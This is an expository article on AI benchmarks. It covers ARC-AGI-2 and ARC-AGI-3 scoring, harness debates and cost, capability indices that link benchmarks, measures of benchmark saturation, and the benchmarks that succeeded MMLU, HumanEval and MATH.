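The foundation tested 407 members of the public in a conference room to give ARC-AGI-2 the official human baseline that ARC-AGI-1 lacked. It paid them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Two to ten people tried each task kept for the evaluation sets, and at least two solved it. The foundation also balanced the public, semi-private and private sets so that people's average accuracy on them differed by no more than one percentage point. Neither occupation nor experience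 with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted how well someone did.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, which is true of the group. Individuals solved 66% of the test inputs they tried. The tasks also take some thought, with an average of 2.7 minutes each in these sessions. (The foundation's later *ARC-AGI-3* report puts it at about five minutes.)

### The price of a solved puzzle

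Running the o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1 had cost thousands of dollars per task, which made its scores hard to compare with those of systems that cost a few cents. ARC Prize now plots every score against cost per task because, according to its *Leaderboard* page, intelligence means solving problems efficiently. This is in the spirit of Chollet's 2019 definition, but cost is a loose substitute for efficiency as he defined it. It doesn't account for how many similar puzzles a model trained on, and it changes whenever a company changes its prices.

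The Kaggle competition limits computation directly. In 2025, entries had 12 hours on four graphics chips, without internet access, to solve 240 tasks, or an average of three minutes per task if solved one at a time.

### Refinement, from 3% to 95.8%

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3, medium effort | 3.0% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, the Kaggle winner | 24.0% | $0.20 |
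| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

(NVARC's score is for the private tasks and the others are for the semi-private ones.)

Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the main theme of 2025 in their report on that year's competition. In its most explicit form, the loop extends Greenblatt's 2024 method, in which GPT-4o wrote programs for a puzzle and corrected the most promising ones once after being shown their errors. The newer systems repeat the correction until a program reproduces every demonstration.

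Jeremy Berman's system wrote its rules in ordinary language instead of code, while Eric Pang's wrote Python and built up a library of useful functions. The company Poetiq wrapped a refinement loop around Gemini 3 Pro, which raised its score by 23 points and multiplied the cost by 38. Later in December, Poetiq reached 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score was on the public tasks, which a model may have seen in training.

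The term "refinement loop" also covers methods that contain no readable program. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, extended the ARChitects' test-time training and added large numbers of artificial puzzles, so its system refined the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model. The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a set of internal working values. It uses the draft to update the working values, uses those to improve the draft, and repeats this up to 16 times. It scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, though the foundation regards the latter score as within noise.

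Reasoning models can do something similar inside a single chain of thought. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens and its slower version, Deep Think, used 138,000. A chain that long leaves room to propose a rule, find that it fails and try another. ARC Prize (2025) expected developers to build more of this refinement into their own products. That may partly explain why scores rose from 54% to 89.2% in six months, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much of the gain came from refinement rather than better pretraining or more practice on puzzles.

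### Green is 3

There is some evidence that models have trained on ARC tasks. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as plain numbers, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC.

This shows that the model had learned the format. It isn't evidence that the hidden tasks leaked, because the colour code appears throughout the public material on ARC. It does fit ARC Prize's belief that leading models have been trained heavily on similar puzzles, though it could not tell how much this training helped.

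### The last ARC-AGI-2 competition

By late 2026 the top commercial models had nearly equal scores. On 120 semi-private tasks, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.8%, a difference of two or three tasks, which is well within the margin of error.

The offline systems had nearly caught up. ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% target on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score and says that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Under the rules on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the top entry would have won that prize whatever its score, because this was the benchmark's last year in the contest.

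*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry. It ran an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters, which the team had to compress heavily to fit the permitted chips. Several copies of the model worked independently, each writing and testing programs for a puzzle. A later stage inspected their solutions and revised the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard.

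In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that closing the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly engineering, but that closing the gap in efficiency needed new science. The claim about efficiency has not held up well. Frieder's system ran on four chips of the same type as in 2025, with the same 12-hour limit, and Frieder attributes the result to many small choices rather than a single breakthrough. However, the system started from a much better open-weight model, and training that model took far more computation than the contest's limits cover.

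### Games without instructions

The first two versions give the test taker all the evidence at once, while ARC-AGI-3 requires the test taker to find it by playing games. Each game shows a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves. Like the earlier versions, the games use no words or familiar symbols. Models get a short prompt saying that they are playing a game and should win, with no explanation of how the game works or what counts as winning.

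One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover which cells are their own piece, what each key does, what the other moving objects are and where to go. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Of these, 25 are public and deliberately easier, and the rest are split equally between a semi-private and a private set. Ten people tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed it the first time they saw it. It also had software play at random and aimed to reject levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

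### Counting the moves

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. If $h_l$ is the human number of actions on level $l$ and $a_l$ is the model's, the level score is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

and an uncompleted level scores zero. The human number is roughly the median among players who finished the level. Squaring the ratio makes waste expensive, so a model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The foundation's text describes this as a maximum score of 115%, but in the printed formula the squaring comes afterwards and the maximum is 132%.)

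Later levels count for more. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, the game's score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a cap, so that great efficiency on the early levels can't make up for failing the later ones. The benchmark score is the average over all games. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

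| Level | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 |

The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 out of 15, or 32%. The cap for four completed levels is 67%, so it does not lower this score. A model can therefore complete most of a game and still get a low score.

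People lose points in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. The "human" score of 100% therefore means finishing every level about as efficiently as a typical successful player.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The harsh formula can't account for scores this low. A model that matches people on the first level of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 6.7% for that game. The best model's overall score is what it would get by doing this in about four of the 55 semi-private games and scoring nothing in the rest.

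### Whose memory counts

ARC Prize's original policy was to test every model with the same prompt and no tools. It had seen Opus 4.6 score 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one specially built at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the grids well enough, and that the harness had supplied strategies that worked only on some games.

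*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. With two Claude models, the harness scored 99% on the 25 public games. The researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model and kept the better result, which inflates the total somewhat. The public games are also easier than the private ones, and anyone building a harness can study them. According to ARC Prize, one entrant in the 2026 competition warned that tests on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard scores.

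OpenAI raised a different objection on 29 July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 screens at most, while some games take hundreds of moves.

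OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, has the model summarise a long history instead of losing the start of it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games, so the two figures don't show which model is better.

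In a reply quoted in the same article, Chollet said that harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", or containing knowledge of its format, are not acceptable. He would accept general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He acknowledged that this lets companies use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost.

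ARC Prize now publishes two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for that model, and Faisal gives both for two later ones:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
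| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest standard score, 81.2%. ARC Prize's main results table, which uses adapter scores for the three models above, lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Fable 5.2 is therefore ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but slightly behind with the adapter.

The detailed results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that much of a model's score with the standard harness reflects how well it writes notes to itself. With the adapter, scores ranged only from 96.7% with reasoning off to 99.9% at high effort. With the standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. It scored lower with a little private reasoning than with none, perhaps because a model that can't reason privately puts its thoughts in the visible reply, where it can read them on the next move.

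The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people, because those tested at the centre could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. But the standard harness is more useful for ranking the best models, because it is the only one on which their scores are far apart.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems would still need many more actions than people, even in games they could win. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as nearly binary. Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

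Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did, and the exact order of the moves it planned. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a route-finder for the maze game, then three more programs for fighting the guards, predicting the patrols, and checking its predictions against the screen.

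Only moves count towards the score, so a model can think for any length of time between them without affecting its score. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, or about $340 per game. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### What each version separates

ARC-AGI-1 separates systems that can work out one simple unfamiliar rule from those that can't. ARC-AGI-2 tests whether they can work out combinations of rules, and still separates models that score similarly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether systems can discover a game's rules and goal by playing it, and keep track of what they have learned over a long game.

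In ARC Prize's table of results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and 83.9% and 81.7% respectively on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4% and Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6%. Some of that gap may come from the harness, since the table doesn't list which one each model used.

GPT-6, using the adapter, passed ARC-AGI-3 in September, less than six months after its launch in March. It has been harder for small offline systems. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

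ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone and real progress in generalization, but does not regard it as proof of artificial general intelligence. The games have a fixed format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a definite goal. Real-world problems often lack all three. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

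## The five tests on one scale, and what replaced them

The five tests cover different subjects, but a language model that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so for these models the tests seem to measure roughly the same ability at different levels of difficulty. MMLU and GSM8K are the easiest for models, HumanEval and MATH are harder, and ARC-AGI-1 is the hardest by a wide margin, though people's scores don't fit this order.

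### Linking tests through shared models

The S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use predicts a score from a model's ability $C$ and a test's difficulty $D$ and slope $\alpha$. It also works in reverse, turning a score $s$ into an ability:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, going from 95% to 98% takes about one unit of ability, as much as going from 50% to 73%.

A model that has taken two tests links them. In this made-up example, both tests have a slope of 1:

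| Model | Easy test (difficulty 0) | Hard test (difficulty 3) | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | – | 0 |
| Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Z | – | 73% | 4 |

Y's scores put it two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard one, so the hard test is three units harder. X and Z have no test in common, but we can now tell that Z is four units more capable than X. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, the old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

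Ho and colleagues used a program to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. GPT-4's estimated ability was 1.60, GPT-4o's was 1.77 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues warn that the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on those, where the curve is almost flat.

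Epoch AI, the research group behind much of this work, now maintains a version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the approach to item response theory, which lets schools compare students who sat different exams. The index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as 0%. Where it knows a benchmark's error rate, it also counts the highest score possible given those errors as 100%.

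### Where the five tests fall

Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI-1 a difficulty of 145.4, so a model needs an ability a little below GPT-5's to score 50%. We can estimate the positions of GSM8K and MMLU from models that were tested on both. The table uses index values and GSM8K scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, and MMLU scores corrected for guessing.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | MMLU, corrected |
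|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 17% | 28% |
| Llama 2 13B | 105.4 | 34% | 41% |
| LLaMA-65B | 111.7 | 54% | 51% |
| Llama 2 70B | 116.8 | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.7 | 92% | 82% |

A model needs an ability of about 110 to score 50% on either GSM8K or MMLU. GSM8K has the steeper curve, with a slope of roughly 0.15 compared with 0.09 for MMLU. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 19 points of ability on GSM8K and 32 on MMLU. The range is probably wider on MMLU because it mixes subjects as different as elementary mathematics and professional law. These estimates are rough, and they are partly circular because the ability index uses GSM8K and MMLU scores.

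The index leaves out HumanEval and includes only the hardest level of MATH, so their positions on the scale are less certain. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Claude 3 Opus, one point higher on the index, scored 60.1% on MATH. If both curves are about as steep as GSM8K's, HumanEval's difficulty is in the low 120s and MATH's is in the mid-120s.

The slope also affects how long a test stays useful. ARC-AGI-1 has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. Ho and colleagues measured a pace that converts to about 13 points a year on the index. At that pace, the best models would cross ARC-AGI-1's useful range in a year and MMLU's in two and a half. MMLU did take about that long, from GPT-3's corrected score of 25% in 2020 to GPT-4's 82% in March 2023.

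### One ability or several

Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI points out that comparing a wide range of models raises these figures. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above GPT-2.

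Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first sum gave similar positive weights to many benchmarks and captured about half of the variation. The second, which was only borderline significant, was high for models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and its top five were all Claude models. The analysis covered only benchmarks created since 2023, so it included none of the five tests.

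Other researchers disagree on the number of underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

A strong general component has two possible explanations. Models may have a single underlying ability, so improving it raises every score. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, which developers improve all at once because customers want models that can do everything. Both would produce similar benchmark scores, but they imply different results on a new kind of task. If there is a single ability, a better model should also do better on the new task, but if the abilities are unrelated, somebody has to train for it.

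Ho and colleagues have some indirect evidence on this. They estimated models' abilities separately from benchmarks that leading developers report and from benchmarks they don't. If developers had to work on each benchmark separately to raise its score, models should look much better on the reported ones. The difference was only 0.12 units, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and could be noise.

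Individual scores fit the second explanation better. Falcon-40B and Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B both have an index of about 104, but Falcon scored 25% on GSM8K and Qwen scored 66%. The Qwen model is much smaller and came out 18 months later, when developers were training heavily on mathematics. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning both have an index of about 136, but on a practice version of the AIME the DeepSeek model scored 51% and Claude scored 22%.

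So a single number ranks general-purpose models fairly well, but targeted training can move one score far from what that number predicts. TinyGSM was an extreme case because it trained small models on 12 million word problems.

### Was ARC-AGI different?

While OpenAI's best MMLU score doubled between 2020 and 2024, its ARC-AGI-1 score rose only from 0% to 5%. That looks like evidence that ARC measured a separate ability. But a single scale predicts almost the same thing, because every model below about 130 should score close to zero on a test with ARC's difficulty and slope. The table applies Epoch AI's curve for ARC-AGI-1 to index values from the earlier version:

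| Model | Index | Predicted ARC-AGI-1 score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128–129 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130–134 | 4–8% | 14% |
| o1-preview | 134.7 | 10% | 18% |
| o3, medium effort | 144.1 | 43% | 53% |

The predictions are too low by up to ten points, but the order is right. This is a weak test, since ARC scores helped determine the curve. Still, for these models, ARC-AGI-1 behaves like a very hard test of the same general ability.

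The scale behaves quite differently for people. Bowman and colleagues paid five people to answer MMLU questions carefully. The five averaged about 63%, which corresponds to an ability of about 110, close to LLaMA-65B's. The online workers in the *H-ARC* study averaged 60.2% on ARC's public evaluation tasks with two attempts, which corresponds to 147, close to GPT-5's. The two groups were different people, but neither was chosen for special expertise. Their abilities on the scale differ by 37 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

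The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had the same difficulty when it added groups of people to the scale as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people ranked above experts in their own fields. Researchers had mostly tested average people on tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, and experts on difficult science. The lab got a sensible order only after removing eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1. When it estimated the missing scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, so missing data explains part of the problem.

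Specialised programs also don't fit on a single scale. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which would put its ability at about 144, level with o3's, but it isn't a language model and couldn't attempt MMLU. ARC-AGI-1 therefore tests abilities that a system can have without school knowledge. Language models gained both those abilities and school knowledge over the same years, perhaps partly because developers trained them on both kinds of task.

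### Twenty-nine saturated benchmarks out of 60

Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text-based benchmarks, they compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of the number of questions, $n$, instead of by $n$ itself as in the usual standard error, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

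Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best scores 90%. With HumanEval's 164 questions, $SE$ is 10.4 points, $R$ is 0.48 and the index is 0.79. With MMLU's 14,079 questions, $SE$ is 3.4 points, $R$ is 1.47 and the index is 0.12. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

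The count of 29 depends heavily on the square root. With the usual standard error, the index in the HumanEval example would be 0.05 instead of 0.79. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

The index also does not measure how high the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated well below their ceilings. Because adding questions lowers the index even if the scores stay the same, the finding that larger benchmarks are less saturated follows partly from the formula.

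Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding the test data doesn't prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to tell whether secrecy helps. At the overall rate, about two of the four would be highly saturated, and if secrecy halved that rate, about one would be. Secrecy also only keeps models from memorising the answers, so a private benchmark can still saturate as models get better at the task.

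Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that remained unsaturated "despite prolonged exposure", a description that fits only its first version. By November 2026 at least five models had tied at 98.5% on that version's semi-private tasks, which gives an index of exactly 1. Expert writing may have delayed saturation, but the study can't separate its effect from that of age, because the crowd-written benchmarks were older.

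### The successors

MMLU's successors require more specialised knowledge or more reasoning. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of four, so a guesser would score only about 10%. GPQA separates specialists from other highly educated people. On its Diamond set, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists scores of 81.2% and 69.7% for two groups of experts, and 21.9% for people with or working towards PhDs in other fields, which is no better than guessing. By August 2026 the best models scored about 95%.

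Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions from many disciplines, and the best score in early 2025 was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

In mathematics, the AIME separated reasoning models from other models. On Epoch AI's practice version, GPT-4o scored 6%, o1 scored 73% and GPT-5 scored 91%. The best scores on the AIME itself are now close to the maximum too.

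FrontierMath includes problems up to research level. GPT-5 scored 27% on its three lower tiers in August 2025, but 43% of the problems in those tiers later turned out to have errors. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as the highest possible score, which makes GPT-5's adjusted score 47%. That result is over a year old and doesn't show what current models can do. A corrected second version of the benchmark has since replaced the first.

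HumanEval's successors test work on whole software projects. SWE-bench gives a model a project and a real bug report, then tests its fix. Akhtar and colleagues recount OpenAI's finding about SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of these problems, that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, applies a stricter standard, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the second version of FrontierCode, the highest in its comparison.
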